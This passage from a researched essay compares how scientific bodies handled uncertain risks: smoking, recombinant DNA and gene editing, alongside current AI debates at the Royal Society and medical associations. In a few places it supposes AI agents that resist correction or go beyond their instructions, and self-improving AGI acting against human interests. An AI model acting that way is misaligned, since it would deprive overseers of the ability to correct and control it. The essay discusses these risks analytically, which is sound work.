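The Society is not fully independent of the AI companies, however. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, became a fellow in 2018, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer xAI. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician who joined the same year, met Hassabis at the induction and later worked with DeepMind on a long-standing conjecture, according to Plus' *enter centaur*. In May 2026 Nurse and Hassabis sat on a panel about AI and science that the Society hosted (the Royal Society's *The Future of Science with AI* (2026)).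 None of this is improper, since an academy of the best scientists in 2026 will include some who build AI, and their knowledge is useful. But the Society can't promise, as the 42 could about themselves, that none of its fellows has significant ties to AI companies.

The Society has about 1,800 fellows and foreign members, so the signers were a little over 2% of them. That share is almost no evidence of what the rest think, because the organisers approached mathematicians and excluded people with company ties. A chemist who fully agreed had no obvious way to join at the start. Gowers feared division over the purpose of mathematics and who should get credit for AI's results, and in August Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* found "little consensus" among mathematicians on those questions. Agreement might be wider on whether AI is moving dangerously fast, since Gowers,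 Green and the 25 medallists all seem to think that something has gone badly wrong, though they seem to differ on what it is.

Before adopting a declaration, the Society could ask its fellows whether they agree with it and publish the answers, including how many declined to respond. This would take weeks, cost very little and bind nobody. Without it, people would ask how many fellows agreed, and nobody could answer.

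### Is "emergency" a scientific finding?

Calling a large danger an emergency implies that ordinary procedures are too slow and that governments should set other business aside, and scientists can't settle that from evidence about AI models. The American Physical Society's Council drew its harshest criticism over arms control, and the Royal Society would be open to similar criticism if it went from describing the speed of AI progress to saying what the Cabinet should do first.

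The signers might answer that waiting for tidier evidence could be fatal. Models had gone from student level to research level in the time a National Academies committee needs to choose its members. On that view, an academy that keeps to its usual pace is assuming that there is no emergency.

Politicians also misuse scientific authority, even when scientists phrase their advice carefully. In his *Anniversary Day Address 2025*, Adrian Smith, Nurse's predecessor, recalled objecting during the pandemic to ministers who said they were "just following the science", as if science were a magic shield and not a struggle with uncertainty. A one-word verdict would be easy to misuse in this way. A government could cite it to justify powers it already wanted, or argue about the word and ignore the reasoning.

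A better text would separate what the fellows know from what they fear. The Society could use its fellows' evidence to show how fast AI's research ability has grown and how little access outside scientists have to the strongest models. It could add that loss of control is a serious possibility, though nobody can state its likelihood with confidence. Since the Society signed the G7 academies' statement of 2024, it would only have to explain a position it already holds and say what has changed. Such a text would disappoint some of the 42, who wanted an alarm, but a minister would find it hard to dismiss.

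### The cost of speaking and the cost of silence

Scientists who favour caution often cite what happened after Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang studied the effects in a preregistered experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023. A randomly chosen group read about the endorsement, and the rest read something about the journal unrelated to the election. Zhang then asked all the participants how much they trusted Nature and scientists in general, and offered them Nature articles on vaccine effectiveness.

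Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less than those who hadn't, and asked for its vaccine articles much less often. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate, so the journal lost trust and seems to have gained almost nothing.

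This is good evidence about partisan endorsements, because Zhang chose at random who read the message, but it applies less well to AI. Nature endorsed a candidate, and the people who lost trust were those who supported the other one. The 42 weren't asking the Society to back a party. A declaration on AI would reduce trust in a similar way only if the public already saw the question as partisan, or came to see it that way because of how politicians responded. The participants were also American, and Zhang measured their reactions shortly after they read a short message. An academy that speaks about AI for years might have quite different effects, in either direction. Experiments on messages about scientific consensus, such as those on climate change, are closer to the case.

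The Society has also drawn criticism by staying silent. Musk's critics complained that he had broken its code of conduct for fellows by promoting conspiracy theories and making malicious accusations against Anthony Fauci, the American government scientist. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop resigned her fellowship over the matter. The Society said only that it dealt with issues about individual fellows in strict confidence. In February 2025 Curry addressed *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* to Smith, then still president, on the blog Occam's Typewriter. He argued that the Society's inaction had damaged its reputation and put in doubt its "fitness to speak on behalf of the UK scientific community". By 3 March, 3,494 people had signed the letter.

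Zhang compared random groups drawn from the public, while Curry gathered signatures from scientists who already agreed with him. His total can't show how many others lost trust in the Society, or how many would have been annoyed if it had acted. The Musk case was also easier than AI, since the Society had a written code and only had to decide whether one fellow had broken it. But most of Curry's signers were researchers, whose respect the Society needs if it wants to speak for science. An academy can lose some of the public's confidence by speaking out, or its own profession's by keeping quiet, and nobody seems to have measured both on the same question.

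The dispute has continued under Nurse. By Curry's account, Musk gave essentially no answer to a letter from the president, and Nurse has now announced a revision of the code. The new version is to take account of fellows' employers, and the fellowship already includes the heads of AI companies. If the Society eventually speaks about the pace of AI, it will need rules for how those fellows take part in the decision.

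## Medical associations, on smoking and on AI

Before members of the Royal Society urged it to warn the public, the Royal College of Physicians, a London society of senior doctors, had faced a similar request. In November 1956 Francis Avery Jones, a stomach specialist, asked the College to issue a statement on smoking and health, but its president refused. Just over five years later the College published a report on smoking that made headlines in Britain and sold even better in the United States. The American Medical Association (AMA) had the same evidence, and it was about to accept research money from cigarette makers.

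### The evidence of 1950

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains that by the early twentieth, doctors in rich countries certified most deaths, and routine statistics showed a very large rise in lung cancer, especially among men in cities. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the College's report, puts the rise among men over 45 at sixfold between 1930 and 1945. Some experts thought doctors had simply become better at diagnosing the disease. *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* reports that Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who investigated the rise for Britain's Medical Research Council, first suspected tarmac or car fumes.

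Doll and Hill used a case-control study, which works backwards from a disease to its possible causes. Interviewers in 20 London hospitals asked 709 patients with lung cancer, and 709 patients of the same sex and similar age with other illnesses, how much they had smoked. Doll and Hill published the results in the British Medical Journal in September 1950. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 men without it (4.2%).

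The gap looks small because nearly all men of that generation had smoked, but the odds show it more clearly. The men with cancer included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, and the men without it included 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers, so the odds of having smoked were about 14 times higher among the men with cancer. The smokers with cancer had also smoked more, with about 26% of them smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the smokers without it.

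Patients can misremember, and an interviewer who knows that a man has lung cancer may press him harder about cigarettes. Doll and Hill could check for this because some patients whom the interviewers believed had lung cancer later turned out to have something else. Their smoking habits resembled the comparison group's.

Doll and Hill concluded that there was a "real association" between smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking was an important cause of the disease. Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham reached similar conclusions in the United States. Doll and Hill then followed more than 30,000 British doctors, so that the results did not depend on patients recalling how much they had smoked, and found the same association.

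### Why the Royal College changed its mind

Lord Brain, the College's president, took a month to answer Avery Jones. According to Berridge, he wrote that every doctor must already know about Doll and Hill's work, so the College could add nothing to the facts. He also wrote that he very much doubted whether the College should advise the public. His point about the facts was fair, since the College had no evidence of its own.

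Robert Platt, who succeeded Brain in 1957, wanted to modernise the profession. George Godber, the government's deputy chief medical officer, was frustrated with his own ministry's inaction. He invited Charles Fletcher, a chest physician well known from television, to lunch, and they agreed to sound out Platt. Avery Jones wrote again in January 1959, and in April the College agreed to form a committee. So a civil servant who couldn't get his own department to act helped an independent society to press it from outside, though readers of the report would have had little idea of this.

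The committee met nine times between 1959 and 1961, often with long gaps. Members wrote papers on their own specialities, and Fletcher drew them together in language the public could follow, although College reports usually went only to doctors. The College had asked for a report on smoking and air pollution, but the committee left out pollution because it thought the evidence was of a different kind and might distract from the case against cigarettes. It also noted that people can avoid smoking but can't avoid the air. The narrower scope made the report more focused, but the separate one on air pollution didn't appear until the early 1970s.

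By today's standards the committee was friendly with the tobacco industry. Companies supplied some of the committee's statistics and saw its report informally before publication. Berridge does not suggest that this softened the conclusions.

The report came out in March 1962. It reviewed the evidence on cancer, lung disease and heart disease, and set out seven steps the government might take, including higher taxes, limits on advertising and restrictions on smoking in public places. The College hired a public relations consultant and held its first press conference. A reporter remarked that a heavy smoker's risk was only one in 23, and Platt asked whether he would fly with an airline if one in 23 of its planes crashed. The College had wanted to print 5,000 copies, but Fletcher insisted on 10,000, and they sold out within days. By autumn 1963 the report had sold more than 33,000 copies in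 Britain and more than 50,000 in the United States.

Ministers were slower. They accepted the science, but the Treasury opposed taxing cigarettes more heavily than pipes and cigars. Lord Hailsham, who led the cabinet committee on smoking, told the industry that the government had no wish to "induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits." Television advertising of cigarettes was banned in 1965, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971. In 1950, 80% of British men smoked, and by 2005 fewer than 30% did (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Nobody can say how much of that fall the College caused. Brain was right that it would add no facts, but he seems to have underestimated the effect of repeating known ones to a new audience.

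### The American Medical Association and the tobacco companies

An expert group reported as early as 1957 that cigarette smoking was an important health hazard, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. In November 1959 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, set out the case against cigarettes in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Two weeks later, a JAMA editorial replied that the evidence was too weak for an all-or-nothing position.

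In June 1961 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Public Health Association and the National Tuberculosis Association asked President Kennedy to appoint a commission on smoking. The AMA did not join them. Little happened until the Royal College's report appeared. In June 1962 Burney's successor, Luther Terry, announced that he would set up a committee.

To choose the committee's members, Terry let interested organisations, including the AMA and the tobacco industry's trade association, strike names from a list of about 150 candidates. He also excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking. The industry could therefore hardly accuse the ten scientists he chose of bias.

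The committee combined the results of existing studies. In 25 case-control studies, the odds of having smoked were on average 5.4 times higher among lung cancer patients than among other people, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths. Those studies compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which individuals smoked. In January 1964 the committee declared smoking a health hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action."

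A few weeks later the AMA's research foundation accepted $10 million from six tobacco companies to study smoking, and the total eventually reached about $18 million. That same month the AMA wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which wanted warnings on cigarette packs. The AMA argued that smokers already knew the dangers, that labels would do little good, and that many livelihoods and much tax revenue depended on tobacco. Congress required a warning in 1965, but the industry got the wording weakened. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* recounts that the first proposals named cancer, heart disease and death, while the final text said only that cigarettes "may be hazardous" to smokers' health. The AMA's letter probably helped the industry, though the industry's own lobbying must have mattered much more.

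The money doesn't prove why the AMA took this line. The AMA was also fighting the government health insurance plan that became Medicare, and critics have long argued that it needed the votes of politicians from tobacco states. But the grant fitted a strategy the industry already had. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the largest companies founded a research committee in 1954 on the advice of John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. The companies aimed to amplify sceptics and keep the question looking open. The AMA's researchers didn't have to produce false findings to help with this, because as long as a large programme was under way, anyone could say that the experts were still looking into it.

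The AMA changed its position on smoking in stages. It began campaigning against it in 1972. In 1978, the final report on the research funded by the tobacco companies confirmed that smoking contributes to chronic lung disease and gravely endangers people with heart disease. This came 28 years after Doll and Hill's paper and 16 years after the Royal College's report.

### What "augmented intelligence" covers

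The AMA moved much earlier on AI. Its House of Delegates adopted a first policy in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. The House's voting procedure allows a policy to pass within months. The policy used the phrase "augmented intelligence", reflecting the AMA's view that the tools should support doctors' decisions and not make them. In June 2024, delegates debated AI intensely, failed to reach consensus and put off the decision until November, according to MDedge. One of the items was a resolution to make "augmented intelligence" the AMA's preferred term.

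The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution from its private practice section, reprints the policies of 2018, 2019 and 2024. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) and *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describe the later additions.

| Adopted | Main risks | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
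| 2018 | Bias, loss of privacy, tools without clinical testing | The AMA itself, by bringing doctors into design and pressing for oversight |
| 2019 | Harm from autonomous tools, pressure on doctors to use AI, contracts that hide faults | Developers, who must accept liability and insure against it; insurers and hospitals, which must not make AI compulsory |
| 2024 | False answers from generative AI, undisclosed use, cyberattacks | Government, through national rules; developers, who must disclose their data and tests |
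| June 2025 | Tools that can't explain their output, research fraud | Developers, who must supply safety data; independent bodies, which must check claims that a tool is explainable |
| June 2026 | AI that diagnoses or prescribes by itself, insurers' automated refusals | Legislators and regulators; insurers, which must reveal their logic and have tools audited at least yearly |

Parts of the AMA's 2024 policy are stricter than anything the computing societies have asked for. It states that voluntary compliance "is not sufficient." It also defines the "qualified human" who should be able to overrule an AI model as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without it. The greater the possible harm, the earlier that physician should step in. The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it, which for an autonomous system is the developer.

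These rules serve patients, but they also protect doctors' income and authority, and it is hard to separate the two. They were tested in Utah, where a company called Doctronic got permission in a pilot project for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, proposed through the AMA's private practice section that the association draft model laws to stop AI from replacing doctors in prescribing and to keep AI "providers" from getting licences. In June the full House told the AMA to study licensing. By November the House had gone further, and the AMA announced the new policy under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

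In August 2026 the AMA's own journal, JAMA, published the opposite case. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that they expected superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, and thought that keeping a human in the loop might make results worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. His reply did not address Emanuel's question of whether AI or doctors get better results for patients.

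The AMA's governance framework of October 2026 addressed the argument more directly by requiring AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This is compatible with November's ban, since a regulator could allow a machine to do one well-tested task without licensing it as a doctor. But if the evidence favours the machine at enough tasks, the AMA will find it hard to defend requiring a physician to check each one.

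### The other medical and psychological associations

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on augmented intelligence in 2019 and replaced it in October 2025. The new text, WMA (2025), covers bias, opaque systems, privacy, unequal access, environmental damage and models that get worse as patient populations change. It also covers the risks that employers will use the data AI collects about doctors to monitor or punish them, and that doctors will lose skills. To address the loss of skills, the WMA wants refresher training and procedures for working without AI when it fails.

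The central rule of the World Medical Association's statement on AI is that a licensed physician must review every AI output before it affects a patient's care. In the preamble, however, the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, so long as humans remain accountable. These positions are hard to reconcile, and a hospital could cite whichever suited it. The WMA assigns duties to developers, hospitals, regulators, researchers and medical schools, among others. It also acknowledges that the term "augmented" intelligence makes for more effective advocacy with policymakers.

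The British Medical Association, which is both a professional body and the doctors' trade union, published its principles on AI in 2024. It wanted robust safety testing of AI tools, regulation that keeps pace with them, and clear rules on legal liability. It also asked health service employers to train staff and to involve staff and patients in adopting new tools. It wanted better computer systems too, because many of the tools would be of little use without them.

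The American Psychological Association has addressed harm outside the clinic. In June 2025 it issued a health advisory about teenagers, who may mistake a chatbot's simulated friendship for a human relationship. It asked developers to build in age-appropriate protections and schools to teach how AI works. That November, it issued a second advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps for psychological treatment. It also called for better evidence and for legislators to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The advisories give responsibilities to families and clinicians too.

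None of these associations has addressed loss of control of AI. Searches in early December 2026 found no medical body with a position on it, though they could have missed a statement from a smaller national association. The WMA came closest when it noted that AI systems may appear to learn and adapt without continuous human input, and it concluded that they need strong human oversight in health care. A doctor who overrules an AI's wrong diagnosis is correcting a system that doesn't resist, which is much easier than controlling one that does.

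### Doctors who asked for a halt

Individual doctors have gone much further. In May 2023, BMJ Global Health published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by Frederik Federspiel, David McCoy and three colleagues in medicine and public health. It appeared three weeks before the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The paper described three dangers from people's use of AI: the manipulation and surveillance of populations, autonomous weapons, and mass unemployment with its effects on health. A fourth danger was self-improving AGI, which might act against human interests. The paper called for a moratorium on developing such AGI until effective regulation was in place.

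The first three dangers rested on familiar public health research, such as studies of how losing a job affects people. The evidence on AGI was thinner. To support the claim that AGI is dangerous, the article relied on a survey in which 18% of respondents from the AI field thought that AGI would be an existential catastrophe. The survey recorded what some AI researchers feared, and doctors have no special way to check whether they were right.

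In *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025), of the University of Nottingham's medical school, observed that writers on AI and health had paid far more attention to bias, privacy and bad advice than to AGI, which he said could threaten public health and even humanity's survival. Like the 2023 article, his paper does not represent the position of any medical association.

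Carlos Umaña, one of Federspiel's co-authors, belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980 and which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Doctors' campaign against nuclear war is a precedent for AI because it concerned a disaster that had not happened. In 1962, a group of Boston doctors from Physicians for Social Responsibility estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine what a thermonuclear attack would do to their city and how few doctors would be left to treat the injured. They concluded that medicine would have no useful response and that the only option was prevention.

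In 1983 an official medical body, the British Medical Association's science board, reached much the same conclusion. It reported that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties from even a single one-megaton bomb. The board could say this without going beyond its expertise because physicists had measured the effects of nuclear weapons, doctors had studied the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the number of hospital beds was public. The finding didn't depend on whether the Soviet Union would attack, which was the part of the question doctors knew least about.

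A medical association could take up AI in the same way, by starting with what its members know best. It could estimate how hospitals would cope with an engineered epidemic, or with an attack that disabled their computers for a month, whether people or an AI system caused it. Governments could use these estimates to judge how much harm one form of loss of control might do, though not how likely loss of control is.

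### How far smoking is a guide to AI

Some of the delay between 1950 and the 1960s was reasonable. Case-control studies were unfamiliar to many doctors, and the first ones left real doubts that studies following people over time had to settle. By 1957 the Medical Research Council, the British government and an American expert group had all accepted that smoking was dangerous. After that, the Royal College held back mostly because Brain believed that advising the public was someone else's job. Medical associations may be quiet about loss of control of AI for a similar reason, but they have a better excuse, because Brain was holding back a finding in his own field.

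Refusing industry money may not be enough to keep a study of AI risk independent. The AMA didn't need tobacco money to study smoking, because the evidence was in hospital wards and death registers that the companies didn't control. Terry's committee could therefore exclude people with a stake and still see nearly all the important evidence. A committee on loss of control of AI could also let each side strike names from the list of candidates, as Terry did, but it would still depend on the AI companies for much of its evidence, and they could set conditions on access.

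The biggest difference is that people could count the deaths from smoking. The ratio of 10.8 was calculated from actual deaths, and a sceptic could check it. A great many people died because of the delay, but it was still possible to act later. Loss of control, if it happened, might not produce a first thousand cases from which to calculate a ratio, and a society that waited for the kind of proof available in 1964 might be waiting for evidence that could arrive only with the disaster. The lack of a count is also a problem for those who raise the alarm, because if they are wrong, no figure will show it and nobody can tell them when to stop.

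People can, however, count early signs of danger from AI. The WMA wants doctors to be able to report incidents involving AI in health care, and medicine has long collected reports of drug side effects. A similar register of cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions or resisted correction would show whether such cases were becoming more common for a given amount of use. Someone would still have to judge what a rise in small incidents implies about a large one, without the kind of death records that researchers had for smoking.

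## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1973 a group of molecular biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger from recombinant DNA, which had not hurt anybody. A year later some of them asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. The pause led to the 1975 conference at Asilomar and then to government rules. By 1977 many biologists thought the danger was small, and their societies were fighting a bill that would have regulated the work much more tightly. People who want AI researchers to act on an uncertain risk often cite the episode as a model, and AAAI's sceptical panel of 2009 chose to meet at Asilomar partly because of it.

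### What the biologists feared

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1972 scientists in California found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular point and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A biologist could therefore splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they would copy the gene millions of times.

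Scientists raised concerns about recombinant DNA before the technique was ready. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned in 1971 to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object because *E. coli* lives in people's intestines. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* work. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces a first, smaller Asilomar meeting to this plan, which Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz was working on. The meeting, held in January 1973, dealt with cancer viruses, and participants found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people.

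*E. coli* can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists feared that an escaped strain carrying recombinant DNA might spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin gene, or DNA from a tumour virus, but nobody knew how likely this was.

### From a letter to a pause

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described the new splicing method at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Two scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants discussed them for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine.

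In an apparent draft of their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". In the published version they wrote only that some might prove hazardous, which better reflected what was known at the time.

The Academy's president, Philip Handler, passed the letter to a new division for the life sciences. The division's executive committee asked Singer who should lead a study, and she suggested Berg. He picked the other members, and seven scientists met for one day at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

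Handler didn't want the result to look like a private letter, so the group became a formal Academy committee shortly before it published. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, feared that the text would single out his field and threatened to write his own. Berg invited Cohen, Boyer and two others to sign. Seven people had settled most of the call for a pause in a day, but it was published with eleven names and the Academy's backing.

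*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The paper also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

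Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the pause. They were hardly neutral witnesses, but the field was small, and most people in it would have heard about a breach.

### Four days in February

The Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants, including 21 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Berg had the final say on the guest list, and nearly all the scientists invited were molecular biologists or worked in closely related fields.

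The scientists at Asilomar argued a great deal. A working group on plasmids had drafted an elaborate classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had experience handling germs that could cause one, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end the pause without the proposed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought the group on animal viruses had been too lenient and wrote a minority report alone. The next day the group adopted a stricter text.

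On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if a laboratory worker fell ill. One suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Fear of outside regulation, as well as the evidence, therefore contributed to the agreement they reached the next day.

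The organisers spent that night writing a statement, which the participants debated until noon. By then Cohen was protesting that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson thought the conference badly lacked expertise on infection, but he voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues. The near-unanimous vote is good evidence that the participants wanted to resume work with safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on the details, which they disputed until the last hour and the organisers redrafted afterwards.

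### Matching the laboratory to the experiment

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the published statement, set out the principle that containment should increase with the estimated risk. Some of the containment was physical, such as air locks. The rest was biological, an idea that Sydney Brenner of Cambridge had championed at the meeting. Researchers would use bacteria and plasmids too weakened to survive or spread outside the laboratory.

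| Level | Main precautions | Experiment that called for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; limited access; safety cabinets for work that could create a spray | Copying DNA from frogs or other cold-blooded animals, in the safest host available |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inward; weakened hosts | Copying random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds |
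| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested hosts | Giving a very virulent human germ resistance to another antibiotic |

A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of mouse DNA in *E. coli* would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria. Mice are warm-blooded, so their DNA was more likely than a frog's to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. Once the biologist had purified a gene and knew that its function was harmless, the gene could go into ordinary strains in a low-risk laboratory.

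Scientists were not to do certain experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It then spent most of the year writing permanent ones. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes the members, who had to vote on risks they couldn't measure, as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Fredrickson, who had just become NIH's director, insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented. NIH issued the rules on 23 June 1976.

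### The societies against the Senate

The biologists had expected the conference to calm people down, but newspapers that had ignored the subject printed scare headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other places held hearings on whether to allow the research. NIH's rules applied to the scientists it funded and, after some months, to those funded by other federal agencies, but not to private companies. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research.

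Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-biologists, to set standards and license laboratories. Harlyn Halvorson, who had just finished a term as president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped lead the opposition. In August 1977, Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that more than two dozen scientific groups had agreed on principles for a law they could accept. They wanted the existing health department in charge, with power to change the standards as knowledge grew, and local committees that included plenty of researchers. A milder House bill met most of these conditions.

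The societies did not oppose all regulation. Many researchers had asked for a national law that spring because towns were starting to write their own rules. The American Society for Microbiology opposed an attempt to abolish NIH's advisory committee in 1996, long after the scare had passed.

Halvorson's main scientific argument was that, in four years of experiments, inserted genes had not made bacteria more able to cause disease and had sometimes made them less so. In June 1977, experts on infection at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had reviewed the evidence on *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, and found it very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed this to the scientists' campaign but was skeptical of their case, pointing out that scientists had also once played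 down radioactive fallout. Congress was divided and passed no law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

The Crimson had reason to be suspicious, since the scientists who said the work was safe were the ones who wanted to do it. A senator in 1977 would have found it hard to tell whether scientists had changed their minds because of data or impatience, and both probably played a part. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Watson, for example, had been campaigning since 1975, which was before most of the data existed.

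But the data were real, and later experience supported them. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. NIH's revised rules, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and lowered containment requirements for others, and by about 1982 little federal oversight was left. Here scientific societies correctly moved opinion towards less concern, whereas histories of risk usually describe them as raising the alarm or failing to.

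### Who should have decided?

Critics objected from the start that scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The signers included Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised how the organisers chose participants, defined the subject and handled dissent.

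The 1976 rules turned out to be too strict, whereas the objection about self-interest implies that insiders will be too lax. Fredrickson thought one reason for the strictness was that the molecular biologists had not brought in enough experts on infection, who knew how poorly K-12 survives in the gut. Anderson made the same complaint more rudely, calling the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Inviting a wider range of people would have helped, though more because of what they knew than because they were independent of the research.

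The critics also said that the organisers had left out ethics and weapons. The programme had a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the lawyers spoke mostly about liability and regulation. Berg and Singer replied that the organisers had deliberately put aside the genetic engineering of people, animals and plants because there was too little time and such uses seemed speculative and far off, whereas laboratory safety was urgent. That was reasonable for a four-day meeting, but it meant that Asilomar never settled the questions that many people now associate with genetic engineering.

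Governments had already agreed a treaty on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this agreement between states with the conference, which individual scientists organised. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its weapons programme, and a vote by biologists surely wouldn't have either.

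According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, when Berg was asked in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the conference and the rules delayed the research by two or three years at most.

### The gene-editing summits

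Forty years later, academies tried something similar with CRISPR, which lets researchers change a chosen gene cheaply and without a large laboratory. If they edit an embryo, the change reaches nearly every cell of the child, who can pass it on. In December 2015 the US academies of sciences and medicine, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held an international summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had opened the 1975 conference, chaired the organising committee. The committee supported laboratory research, but said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to produce children until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. In 2017 a National Academies committee sounded somewhat more permissive, writing that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight.

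In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to protect them from HIV. The organisers condemned the work, and Baltimore called it a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still considered such editing unacceptable.

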